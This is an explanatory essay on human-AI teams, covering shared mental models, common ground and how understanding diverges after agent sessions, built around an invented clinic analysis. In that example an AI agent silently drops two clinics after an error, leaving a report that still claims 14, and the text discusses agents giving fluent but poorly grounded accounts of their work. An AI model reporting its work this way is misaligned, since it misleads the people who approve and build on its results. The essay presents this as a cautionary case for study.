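# Human-AI teams: keeping people's understanding in step with what the AI has done

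## What people in a team need to know about work done with AI

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that have to coordinate to finish a task. Most of the vocabulary for these teams comes from older research on how teams coordinate. Field studies of military teams began in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *Agents* are newer. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as editing files or running tests, towards a goal someone has given it. It can do a lot of work in an afternoon, often with only one person watching, and that person's colleagues may then have to approve the work or continue it.

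In this invented example, Ana works for a group of 14 clinics that recently began texting patients appointment reminders. She wants to know whether the texts reduce missed appointments, so one afternoon she has an agent analyze the clinics' records. Over three hours the agent takes about 140 steps, opening files, writing and running code, hitting errors and trying something else. Ana steps in a few times. Two clinics write their dates in an unusual format, so she tells the agent to convert them. She drops a comparison with the previous winter because she remembers that a strike closed several clinics then. After a clinic manager tells her on the phone that a late cancellation costs as much as a no-show, she has the agent count both as missed. By five o'clock she has a four-page report with the finding that the texts cut missed appointments by 18%.

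She hasn't noticed two errors in the report. When the date conversion failed, the agent printed a one-line warning and continued without the two clinics, but the report still gives the number of clinics as 14. The agent had also drafted the report's definition of a missed appointment before the phone call, and that definition still covers only no-shows.

Ana is the *director*, the person who instructs the AI and takes part in the session. Ben, who has to approve the report, is a *reviewer*, a colleague who was not in the session and must judge its result. Chen, who will continue the analysis next week and add a second year of records, is a *successor*, a person or another AI that takes over unfinished work. The *session context* is everything that built up during the afternoon: instructions, replies, files read, failed attempts, choices and reasons. The *trajectory* is only the recorded sequence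 of the agent's stated reasoning, actions and tool outputs. Here it shows the agent changing its code to count late cancellations, but has no trace of the phone call that explains why.

### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team

A *mental model* is a person's working picture of a task, system or teammate, used to explain and predict it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a research review, cites Donald Norman's point that these models are full of gaps and shortcuts and can be useful even when they are wrong. Norman's example is people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to. Ana's model of the agent might be that it fixes data problems once she points them out. If it did so the last ten times, she can reasonably expect the same this time, but she doesn't yet know what the agent did.

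Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas carried the idea over to teams in 1990, to explain how expert crews coordinate without having to talk, and developed it with Converse in a 1993 paper. *Shared mental models* are mental models held by different team members that are compatible enough for them to coordinate. They help because each member can form accurate expectations of the task and of the others, and act on those expectations; DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies and found a positive link with team performance. The 1993 paper proposed that effective teams share four models, which Lim and Klein (2006) also take as their starting point:

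- The equipment model covers the technology and how it works. For Ana's team this includes the agent's trouble with unusual dates.
- The task model covers procedures, possible outcomes and what to do about them, such as which appointments count as missed.
- The team model covers what teammates are like. Ben, say, is strong on statistics and has never worked in a clinic.
- The team interaction model covers roles and communication: Ben approves the report before anyone outside sees it, and Chen takes over on Monday.

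Later researchers often reduce the four to two, knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team. An agent is hard to place in either scheme because it is equipment that also chooses its own steps. Ana has to predict what it is likely to do and when it will stop and ask, much as she would with a colleague.

*The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, by Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, says in a footnote that team members need compatible knowledge, so that they can interpret and predict one another's behaviour, and that overlap is not the critical thing. The example is a fighter aircraft with a pilot and an officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't have to understand the radar in detail, but should know when the radar scope lacks some crucial piece of flight information, so as to pass it to the officer. Stout and colleagues offer this as a plausible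 guess, since they had no experiments that settled which parts of the knowledge a crew must hold in common. In *Reflections on shared cognition* (2001), Cannon-Bowers and Salas, two of the originators of the idea, still listed what must be shared, and what "shared" means, among the open questions.

Too much overlap between team members' mental models may also do harm. According to *Shared mental models and task decomposition* (2022), members who can split a task into fairly separate parts don't all need similar models, and unnecessary overlap may overload them. If Ben had to read all 140 steps before approving anything, he would be slow and might well skim past the one line that matters. Team members can also all hold similar knowledge and all be wrong, warned Nancy Cooke, whose work on measuring team knowledge the 2022 review relies on.

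Teams can work with only partly overlapping knowledge because their members know who knows what. Psychologists call this *transactive memory*, in which members divide up what they learn and remember, and rely on one another for the rest. Daniel Wegner first analysed it in couples. Not everyone has to know a fact, as long as everyone who needs it knows whom to ask. Chen doesn't need to know about the strike if Chen knows that Ana dropped a comparison with last winter and can explain why.

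An agent is a less dependable memory aid. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper, that agents can respond only to what is available to them, while reasons and assumptions often stay in people's heads. If Ben opens a new session and asks why last winter is missing, the agent may produce an answer even though nobody ever gave it the reason.

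For the clinic analysis, a workable division of knowledge might look like this:

| Person | About the task | About the team | Can leave to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, director | What the agent did with the two clinics' dates, and which of its choices affect the 18% | What Ben will check and what he will take on trust; when Chen starts | How to fit in the second year's records |
| Ben, reviewer | What counts as missed, which clinics and months the figure covers, how uncertain it is | Whether Ana or the agent made each choice, and who checked it | Failed attempts that had no effect on the result |
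| Chen, successor | Every choice the second year has to match, and what the agent tried and gave up | Whom to ask about the strike; which steps the agent can do unsupervised | The wording of the first report |

### Awareness of the moment, and common ground

Mental models stay in long-term memory whatever a person is doing. *Situation awareness*, a concept from Mica Endsley's research on pilots and military command, is a person's knowledge of the present situation, which they form by applying their mental models to what is in front of them. Endsley divides it into three levels, each of which depends on the one before: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means for the goal, and projecting what comes next.

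Ana's problem began with perception. She missed one warning in the output of 140 steps, so she couldn't understand that the 18% is based on 12 clinics, not 14. Ben is in a worse position, because he can see only the four pages, which give the number as 14. Chen's job depends on projection. The second year's files probably contain the same odd dates, and the conversion will probably fail again, but Chen can't foresee that without knowing about the first failure.

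Projection may be the level that agents disturb most. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent keeps choosing tools, setting intermediate goals and replanning after someone starts it, so an accurate understanding of the work may be wrong an hour later. Older theory assumes that repeated updating brings teammates' understanding closer together. Lou and colleagues think that with agents it could sometimes drive their understanding further apart. Their paper is a conceptual commentary with no new experiments, so this is a reasoned concern more than a finding.

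Ana, Ben and Chen could each have good awareness and still fail to coordinate, because none of them would know what the others had understood. *Common ground* is what collaborators know and know that they all know. In their 1991 account, which Lindley and colleagues build on, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe how people establish and repair common ground through conversation. This is easiest when people can respond to each other immediately, and harder when they work at different times. Later researchers of learning describe the exchange as a cycle in which one person states their view, and another checks it, asks for clarification, accepts or rejects it, and says what they now think.

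Suppose Ana messages Ben that late cancellations count as missed, and he reads it. Both now know the rule, but Ana doesn't know that Ben knows it. If he doesn't object, she can't tell whether he agrees or hasn't read the message. Ben could settle this with a one-line reply. Chen is away until Monday and can't reply before then, so Ana's note has to answer questions that Chen hasn't asked yet.

Putting information on a shared screen or in a shared folder does not show who has noticed it. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large display for everyone to see. The brigade commander still called one of his staff about it, because the technology gave him no way to tell whether that person had noticed.

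### What joint work requires of an agent

Klein and colleagues list common ground as one of four requirements for *joint activity*, their term for an extended set of actions by people coordinating with each other. Participants must also be predictable to one another and *directable*, meaning that others can deliberately change what they do as conditions and priorities change. Finally, they must enter a *Basic Compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and keep coordination from breaking down. The Compact includes duties to repair mistaken assumptions when they discover them and to signal before dropping out.

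By this standard, Ana's agent did poorly when it failed at the date conversion and went on to the next step. It did print a warning. But Klein and colleagues also ask team members to direct each other's attention to what matters without overwhelming one another with minor messages, and one line among 140 steps of output barely does that. They also ask everyone to limit the effort that coordination takes, so an agent that reports everything with equal emphasis wouldn't meet the standard either.

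Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, wrote that designers should ensure from the start that people can see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and can redirect it when they see a need. Ana could do both to some degree while the session ran. Ben can do neither, because he reads the report hours after the choices were made. He can send it back, but by then everything else in it depends on those choices.

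Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no current or near-future automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact as people do. They thought future agents might at best take part like a young child or a novice, who takes language literally and anticipates poorly. The comparison is out of date for language but more relevant to maintaining common ground. Lindley and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models made fewer of the conversational moves that establish understanding than people did, and seemed to respond as if common ground already existed. Klein and colleagues also noted that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable, a trade-off that still applies.

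Lindley and colleagues use "understanding" to mean the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces in relation to the team's context, without claiming that the agent comprehends as a human does. In this sense, Ana's agent understands the rule on late cancellations if the rule is somewhere in the material it works from and its code counts late cancellations. Ana can and should check both, because either can be true without the other. Showing that the understanding is *shared* also requires comparing it with what the people think. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* faults some robotics research for crediting a robot with a "shared" mental model without any means of comparing that model with a person's.

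Some researchers would rather not call an AI system a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word misleads users about what they are getting. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control. The National Academies committee grants that AI systems fell well short of good teammates in 2022, but keeps the word "team" because it draws attention to interdependence, which a soldier and a map don't have. It denies that being on a team implies equal authority. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, add that people who see agents only as tools underuse them, but concede that an AI cannot be fully responsible for a decision. The choice of word changes little for Ana, Ben and Chen, because on either view a person answers for the 18% and needs to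 know enough to do so.

### Three gaps

Norman distinguished between a system, its design documents, and a user's picture of the system. The same distinctions apply to a team's work with an AI agent, except that each person on the team may have a different picture of the work.

One gap is between what the AI did and what the director believes it did. Ana thinks the agent converted the dates, but it left out two clinics. Such gaps existed before agents. Klein and colleagues recall that the most automated flight decks often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Agents make the gap easier to overlook because they also produce fluent accounts of their own work, and Lou and colleagues warn in their 2026 commentary that a coherent account can mask weak grounding in evidence. If the agent had finished by reporting that all dates were now consistent,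 Ana would have felt reassured without having any better reason to be. The volume of work also matters. In a machine-learning research team that Lindley and colleagues studied through a workshop, interviews and a survey, members said that agents increased output and widened the distance between what the team produced and what any one person understood.

There is a different gap between the director and her colleagues. Ana knows about the strike and the phone call, but Ben and Chen don't. Lindley and colleagues saw this kind of gap when they followed four people in a small scientific team between March and June 2026. When team members passed on code and analyses that an agent had generated, colleagues often learned what had been done but not why, which they needed to know to continue the work. The researchers call their cases illustrative, and four people can't show how common the problem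 is.

The written record can also differ from what happened. The report on Ana's analysis still defines a missed appointment as a no-show, although the code also counts late cancellations. Ana knows this, but following the agent's work more carefully would not have corrected the report, so this gap needs separate treatment. Lindley and colleagues found this problem in a repository where they keep their team's goals, specifications and meeting transcripts. Although they had 186 transcripts on file, the goals and specifications often stayed as first written while the team's thinking changed, and records of people's sessions with agents were never added to the wider repository.

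Narrowing one gap can leave the others open or widen them. If Ana briefs Ben thoroughly, he will believe as firmly as she does that the code used records from 14 clinics. If she saves the full trajectory, the warning is on file, but it helps only someone who reads that far. Ana's briefing and the report both give the number as 14 because both took it from her first instruction to the agent, so the match is not evidence about which records the code used. Ben might still sensibly compare the two and take the match as confirmation.

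## How colleagues' understanding comes apart after an AI session

When Ana typed her first instruction at two o'clock, she, Ben and Chen knew roughly the same amount about the analysis. By five, without anyone keeping secrets, Ana knew a good deal that Ben and Chen had no way of knowing, and the agent had made choices that none of the three knew about. Most of the difference came from things that happen in almost any session with an agent.

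### What builds up during a session

The request changes during the session. Ana began by asking whether the texts reduce missed appointments. By five she was asking a narrower question, whether no-shows and late cancellations, taken together, fell after the texts began, leaving out last winter. Ben is still thinking of the original question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, asked three junior researchers to put questions from their own work to a research agent for two weeks, and to reword any question whose answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases the final wording contained information that the first lacked, so a colleague who had seen only the first version would have missed something. Most often the added information was a limit on scope, such as a time period or a population (45% of the 176), or a precise technical term (37%). The 203 cases include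 only questions that somebody reworded, so they don't show how often a first request is good enough.

Ana and the agent also reject some options, which the report leaves out. She drops last winter from the analysis, and the agent tries two ways of matching patients between files before a third works. Someone who never saw the rejected options may propose them again or assume nobody considered them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who tried out a web-browsing agent knew it was following one of many possible paths and wanted to see more of the others.

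The agent also made choices that nobody stated. Ana never told it what to do with a patient who misses an appointment and rebooks the same day, or whether a clinic with 200 patients should count as much as one with 9,000, so the agent decided. To study how agents handle such gaps, Wen and colleagues deleted details from complete research questions and gave the incomplete versions to three agents. With all the removable details gone, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions. One agent, built on GPT-5.4, asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the two smaller ones did so in 2% at most. One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, an agent wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its answer covered half as much of what the original question called for.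 Citations supported the agents' claims about as often as they did with the complete questions, so checking the sources wouldn't have revealed the change of subject.

How much an agent assumes without saying so depends on the model. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with simulated users. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller versions, stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often left them unstated. One example in the paper is a travel plan that assumes the traveller has a car. Knowing which habit its model has is useful to a team, but even a stated assumption reaches only the person in the session. If the agent tells Ana that it will treat a same-day rebooking as kept, Ben still does not know about that assumption.

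Planning more carefully at the start only partly helps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* points out that many of an agent's assumptions arise at points nobody can predict during planning, and that asking about every one would burden the user. Asking more often does let the user make more of the decisions. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers added features to a program, once with the coding agent Claude Code and once with Aporia, a tool that asks the programmer yes-or-no design questions. They made about three times as many decisions with Aporia. Presumably many of the same choices also came up with Claude Code, and the agent made them itself.

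Finally, later steps build on earlier ones. Once the agent has left out two clinics, every later rate and chart covers only the other 12. Ana's instructions also build on earlier steps. "Use the second version, but by month" means nothing to Ben, who saw neither version. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, found this pattern with COTRACE, which uses language models to split a conversation into separate requirements and trace each one to whoever introduced or prompted it. They checked by hand a sample of 30 requirements that users had introduced. When the AI had influenced the user, it was most often (60%) by producing a draft or other output that the user then reacted to.

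### Sixty choices

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's session involved 60 choices that could reasonably have gone another way. She made 11 of them herself and noticed 21 more as the agent made them, so she knows about 32. She doesn't know about the other 28, including the choice to leave out the two clinics. The report, which is the only written summary Ben has, lists 6 of the 60, all of which Ana knows about.

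Ben is missing 54. He can get 26 of those by asking Ana, if he knows what to ask and she still remembers. Ana can't help with the other 28, so someone has to read the code or the trajectory. The report also gives Ben two wrong answers where he might otherwise have had none, because it puts the number of clinics at 14 and defines a missed appointment as a no-show. A software team can have the same problem with a *pull request*, a proposed change submitted with a description for others to review, when the description leaves out the intent.

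Ben doesn't need all 54, which probably include the choice of chart colours. He needs the ones that could change the 18%, but he can't pick them out because nobody has written a list.

No study has counted whether someone like Ana would be unaware of nearly half the choices in her own session, but the COTRACE work comes close. Kim and colleagues applied their method to 638 real conversations with chat assistants. People did between 75% and 89% of the work of shaping goals overall, but the AI's share was larger for detailed requirements, at 33% in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Some of the conversations were with older models such as GPT-4.

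When people worked with older models set up as agents, the AI's share of detailed requirements was much lower, between 5% and 18%. Agents might leave more to the user, but the difference might also be partly due to what the method can detect. COTRACE works from the exchange between the user and the AI, and in the researchers' simulations agents tended to act first and report afterwards. When the researchers made the AI send a message before each action, its share of requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. COTRACE may therefore miss choices that an agent makes in its code without mentioning them, such as a date format.

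Kim and colleagues also had ten people plan a trip with an AI and then look at a COTRACE analysis of their own conversation. Nine said it helped them notice things about the collaboration that they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On average, participants lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The group was small, and the numbers on the screen may have swayed them. Still, they had been present for the whole conversation and had just finished it. In written feedback for *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who had used coding agents likewise reported a poor grasp of the code the agents had written.

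### A second session on top of the first

On Monday Chen opens a new session to add a second year of records, from before the texts began, and gives the agent Ana's report and code. The older files come from a different booking system, so the agent writes new code for them, using the report's definition of a missed appointment. The new code leaves out late cancellations, which the code for Ana's year counts as missed. Missed appointments before the texts now look rarer than they were, and the estimated benefit of the texts falls from 18% to, say, 11%. Chen reasonably concludes that the extra data has made the estimate more cautious.

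Suppose this session involves another 40 choices. Chen knows of 22 and mentions 4 of them in an updated report, which all three colleagues read.

| | After Ana's session (60 choices) | After Chen's session (100 choices) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana knows | 32 | 36 |
| Chen knows | 6 | 28 |
| Ben knows | 6 | 10 |
| Nobody knows | 28 | 46 |

Ben knew 10% of the choices after each session, but one person knew more than half of them after the first session and nobody did after the second.

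Even these counts overstate the team's understanding, because the new choices depend on the old ones. To see why the estimate fell, someone has to know both that Ana's code counts late cancellations and that Chen's doesn't. Ana knows the first and Chen may know the second, but neither has any particular reason to bring it up, since each thinks there is only one rule.

Lou and colleagues describe a loop of this kind in their theoretical commentary. An AI system adjusts to people's responses, which earlier AI output has shaped, so repeated exchanges can settle on an account that is locally coherent but wrong overall. Chen's agent got its definition from a passage that Ana's agent had drafted. If Chen asks the agent to check its work against the report, the two will match even if the definition is wrong.

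### Four kinds of divergence

"Ben doesn't understand the analysis" is too vague to act on. *Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of difference between teammates' mental models. The last column of the table applies them to the clinic team.

| Kind | Meaning | Ana's team | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | One person's picture lacks something that another person knows | Ben doesn't know that a strike closed several clinics last winter | Ana mentions it, or Ben asks about the missing winter |
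| Contradiction | One person believes something and another believes the opposite | Ana believes that late cancellations count as missed; Ben, going by the report, believes that they don't | They each state the rule and compare |
| False belief | Established facts contradict the belief | Ana and Ben both believe that the 18% covers 14 clinics | Someone checks which records the code used |
| Unsupported belief | Nothing available confirms or contradicts the belief | Chen believes that the texts work by reminding forgetful patients | Someone asks how Chen knows |

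Comparing notes finds the contradiction but not the false belief, because Ana and Ben agree about the 14 clinics.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tested the scheme on 20 pairs of people playing a video game, with no AI teammate. One player, the spotter, had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far. The other, the photographer, had strong binoculars but depended on the spotter's descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels. The researchers used a language model to infer each player's beliefs from the transcripts, and counted 1,447 discrepancies, between 44 and 176 per pair.

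Omissions were by far the most common discrepancy, and they stayed fairly steady from level to level. Contradictions varied more, and many pairs had fewer of them by the last level. False and unsupported beliefs were rare. A pair's average number of discrepancies over the first three levels predicted its count on the fourth moderately well (a correlation of 0.56), although Kowalyshyn and Scheutz caution that this may only mean some pairs have more discrepancies than others throughout.

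The game deliberately gave the two players different information, so it isn't surprising that omissions were most common. An AI session also leaves a director and her colleagues with different information, which is a reason to expect mostly omissions there too. False beliefs may be more common with an agent than in the game, because a single wrong line in a fluent report reaches everyone who reads it. Nobody has tested either guess. Ana should probably start by asking Ben about what he hasn't heard, before they look for disagreements.

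### When everyone has their own AI

In many teams, each member works with an AI separately and knows little about what happened in their colleagues' sessions. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) put twelve researchers into three teams and gave each team 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, using AI tools as they liked. All three teams had trouble combining what their members had produced in private sessions. In one team, Claude drafted a hypothesis summary full of unexplained acronyms, which the other members found hard to follow. In another, a single member merged the pieces by personal judgment. When asked what they would change, all three teams wanted to go through the stages one after another instead of working in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model.

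Observers sat with the teams and logged 33 uses of AI. For 27 of these, they didn't record whether the team accepted, changed or rejected the output. Sankaran and Banerjee note that people may have decided privately or the observers may have fallen behind. The study had no comparison teams working without AI, and a 100-minute deadline would strain any group, so they offer the silos as a hypothesis. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) reports a similar problem in pair programming. Participants found that separate AI assistants split the partners' attention, and they rated one shared assistant as less disruptive.

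People may also be wrong about how their colleagues use AI. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues, 2026) followed 103 pairs of students who spent a month programming a computer game together. In three surveys, students estimated what percentage of their own and their partner's programming involved AI. The researchers measured misalignment by how much the partners disagreed about who relied on AI more, as when each claims to be the heavier user.

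Before the first joint session, 24% of pairs were substantially misaligned. By the end, after weeks of meeting in person to program together, 14% were, but a quarter of pairs had become more misaligned. Pairs that were more misaligned at the start had slightly lower project scores (a rank correlation of −0.20), but misalignment at the later surveys was not linked to scores. The association was mostly in pairs with weak earlier programming results. For a pair whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, misalignment at the researchers' threshold for "substantial" corresponds to a project score about 3 points lower out of 100, compared with almost no difference for a pair one standard deviation above average.

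The study can't show that the misjudgments caused the lower scores. Partners who rarely talk might misjudge each other and also write worse software. All the figures for AI use are the students' own estimates. The study is also about how much AI a partner uses, which is very different from knowing what the AI did.

Its most useful result for a working team may be that students largely assumed their partner used AI for the same tasks as they did. The median correlation between a student's own pattern of use and their guess about the partner's was 0.73. After Graf and colleagues removed the effect of this assumption, the guesses were only weakly related to what partners reported, at 0.16 in the middle of the project and 0.23 near its end. If Ben reads every line an agent writes for him, he may well assume that Ana does the same.

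### Three teams that shared their files

The obvious remedy is to put everything in one place. Lindley and colleagues studied three teams, including their own, that had tried this to different degrees.

The small scientific team had gone furthest in adapting how it worked with agents. Its people and agents shared a store called Common Context, which held slides, notes, specifications, data definitions and earlier work. The researchers followed four members from March to June 2026 through two group interviews, four individual interviews, five observed working sessions and a selection of chat transcripts. Some of those sessions went well. The members gathered around one screen while the agent asked them structured questions, a practice they called question loops. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question, revealing differences they might otherwise not have noticed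 for some time.

But only one person could type. The others argued and reframed the problem out loud, and much of what they said never entered the prompt or the specification, so the store often lacked the discussion behind their agreement. People also didn't necessarily check the store for updates, and it didn't highlight what had changed. Agents didn't reliably bring up earlier material when it became relevant.

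The machine-learning research team relied mainly on meetings. It set objectives every quarter, worked in two-week sprints with a review after each, and met weekly about each feature. Seven members took part in a workshop, seven individual interviews and a follow-up survey between February and June 2026. They said that everyone sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success. Because nobody openly disagreed, these differences often lasted until the next meeting. The reasons for a decision, and the alternatives the team had rejected, mostly stayed in attendees' memories. Anyone who missed a meeting caught up by talking to someone, which again left no record.

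The third case is the researchers' own shared repository, the Assembly, which they used and documented from March to October 2026 through written reflections, working notes and meeting transcripts. They aimed to record as much of their work as possible in files that people and agents could read. With so much on file, it became hard to tell what an agent was drawing on. Agents consulted the goals and specifications first, and these tended to be out of date.

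Access to shared information was not enough in any of the three cases. The scientists' files lacked reasons, the machine-learning team's knowledge was scattered over chat channels, slides, code and personal notes, and the Assembly had plenty of material but no indication of which parts still applied. Similarly, if Ana puts the report, the code and the full trajectory in a shared folder, Ben will find two definitions of a missed appointment and won't be able to tell from the folder which one applies.

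The cases don't show how much of this is due to AI, because none of them includes a comparison team without agents. People who worked in research groups twenty years ago will recognise much of the machine-learning team's trouble, though members of that team did attribute the growing volume of output to agents.

### Build, act, drift, rebuild

From these cases and older research on cooperative work, Lindley and colleagues derive a cycle:

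- **Build.** People and agents establish enough common understanding to act. They don't have to agree on everything, but they need to know how their differences affect the next step. Ana, Ben and Chen did this when they settled on the original question.
- **Act.** Someone works on that basis, and the work changes it. Ana's session started from the original question and ended with a different one.
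- **Drift.** People's interpretations move apart. This can be useful, as when Ben's distance from the work helps him spot a weak argument. It becomes a problem when the interpretations lead to incompatible actions, as with the two definitions.
- **Rebuild.** People restore enough common understanding for the next step, possibly with several interpretations still standing.

The stages can overlap, and people often repair small misunderstandings while they work.

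The framework also separates a document from its status. A goal or plan can be current or out of date, upheld or superseded, accepted or opposed, and its status can differ between people and change over time. The report's definition was current at three o'clock, but Ana's phone call then superseded it without changing the text. Lindley and colleagues want teams and their tools to track this status and the evidence for it, in addition to storing the document.

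Teams can't rebuild their shared understanding after every small change, so the researchers focus on *consequential moments*. These occur when someone is about to act on a document or plan whose status is uncertain, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people. The researchers suggest looking for actions that are hard to reverse, responsibility passing to someone else, or the team committing itself to one interpretation. Ben's approval is a consequential moment because the clinics may act on the 18%. The start of Chen's session is one too, but Ana's choice of chart colours isn't, even if many people disagree about it.

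This is a sensible way to decide where to focus effort, but Lindley and colleagues haven't yet tested it on new cases. They developed the framework from the same cases they use to illustrate it. One of those cases is their own workplace, and AI helped analyse the interviews in the other two. The cycle is also general enough to fit almost any project after the fact. To test it properly, a team would name its consequential moments in advance and then see whether serious misunderstandings cluster there.

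### How fast it happens

A short search of preprints from 2025 onward found no study that directly measures how quickly colleagues' understanding diverges after an AI session, for example by questioning the person who directed the AI and an absent colleague at intervals and tracking the difference between their answers. The search didn't cover older research on human teams, which may include such a study.

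The shortest intervals come from the video game, where pairs averaged about 18 discrepancies per eight-minute level. The players started with different information, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz ignored the timing within each level, so this figure doesn't show how fast their understanding diverged. In Kasibatla et al.'s Aporia study, programmers spent 25 minutes on a task and then described from memory how their new feature behaved. When they had worked with Claude Code, 12.1% of the behaviours they described didn't match the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open the papers. So a gap between what the person directing the AI believes and what the code does can be measurable in under half an hour, but the study didn't test the programmers' colleagues.

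The evidence on differences in colleagues' understanding comes mainly from people's own accounts. The teams in the research sprint reported trouble within 100 minutes, and the machine-learning team described differences that built up between meetings. Of the groups covered here, researchers repeatedly surveyed only the student pairs about each other's AI use, and on average the pairs' beliefs became more consistent over the month.

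The rest is inference. Ben falls behind as soon as Ana or the agent makes a choice that affects him and nobody tells him, so a gap opens within minutes. It should grow faster when a session produces more of these choices and he hears about fewer of them. If so, the number of days that have passed is a poor measure of the gap. It doesn't grow over a weekend when nobody touches the analysis, but one busy afternoon with an agent can leave Ben 54 choices behind. A weekly meeting might therefore come too late for Chen, who would do better to talk to Ana before opening the second session.

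## Measuring whether a team shares an accurate understanding

Suppose that before Ben approves the report, a colleague reads the agent's code and writes ten yes/no questions about what the agent did. Ana and Ben answer separately. Ana gets 8 right and Ben gets 5. They give the same answer to 7 questions, but 2 of those answers are wrong.

| Question | Correct answer | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
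| Does the 18% cover all 14 clinics? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does a patient who misses an appointment and rebooks the same day count as missed? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do late cancellations count as missed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did Ana, rather than the agent, decide to leave out last winter? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the agent try other ways of matching patients before the one it used? | Yes | Yes | No |
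| Five questions that the report answers correctly | – | All right | All right |

How well the two people score depends on the measure. *Similarity* is the share of questions they answer alike, here 70%. *Accuracy* is the share each person answers correctly, which averages 65%. Both are right on only half the questions, but at least one is right on 80%. Nancy Cooke calls this last figure *knowledge distribution*, and it suits a team whose members know whom to ask.

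Similarity is the easiest measure to collect, because nobody has to know the right answers. But it would rise to 100% whether Ben adopted all of Ana's answers, which would give both a score of 8, or Ana adopted all of Ben's, which would give both a score of 5. The two errors they share would remain either way, because Ben isn't right about anything that Ana has wrong.

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* distinguishes between comparing people with a theoretically ideal model, which may be hard to work out, and comparing them with an expert. For this analysis, the key has to come from the code and its output. If Ana, the obvious expert, wrote it, she would score 10, Ben would score 7, and the two errors they share would count as correct.

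The team could also measure *compatibility*, meaning whether people's actions would fit together. Most researchers in this field think that the expectations a mental model produces matter more than how the person represents it. So the colleague might ask Ana and Chen what each would do with a late cancellation in the second year's records. For some matters, compatibility is all a team needs. For example, people passing in a corridor can keep left or right, as long as they all do the same. Compatibility isn't enough for the number of clinics, because Ana sends the report and Ben approves it, so their actions fit together, but the clinics still get a wrong figure.

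Cooke also proposed measures for specialists, which test people only on what their own role requires or only on what their colleagues' roles require. Ben can skip the question about matching patients because the failed attempts didn't affect the result. He then scores 5 out of 9, and a reviewer ought to know the other 4 answers.

A test of ten yes/no questions doesn't distinguish understanding from guessing very well. Someone guessing at random would get 5 right on average, which was Ben's score, and would get 8 or more about one time in 18. "How many clinics does the 18% cover?" is a better question because a guess will rarely be right.

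### Methods and their costs

A test of a team's understanding can only measure what its writer thinks to ask about, and someone who trusted the report wouldn't think to ask whether it covered 14 clinics. It's therefore safer to draw questions from the code and the trajectory, starting with warnings and failed steps, than from the report.

Psychologists who study shared mental models most often compare how people organise concepts. Each member gets a list, such as "no-show", "late cancellation", "missed appointment" and "reminder text", and rates how closely each pair is related. A program such as Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network of linked concepts, and an index measures how closely two people's networks match. Ten concepts require 45 ratings per person, and twenty require 190. Some researchers have people sort cards or draw a concept map instead. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe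 card sorts and paired ratings as slow and laborious, and least practical in the medical, military and disaster work where shared models are supposed to matter most. A network might show that only Ana connects late cancellations with missed appointments. It wouldn't show that two clinics are missing, because that is a fact about one dataset, not a relation between concepts.

Another method is to stop the work and ask. In Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter occasionally pauses a simulation and asks the person about the current situation. The answers measure awareness at that moment, and researchers sometimes use them to infer the person's mental model. The pauses can be short. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) paused people three times during a joint map-drawing task, for 10 to 20 seconds each time, to ask about the team's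 goal, the partner's intentions and their own reasoning. Pausing an agent is also easier than pausing a flight. The main problem is that a question draws attention to its subject. If someone had stopped Ana at four o'clock and asked how many clinics the code had read, she would probably have checked, which would have changed the understanding being measured, though a team that only wants a correct report may not mind.

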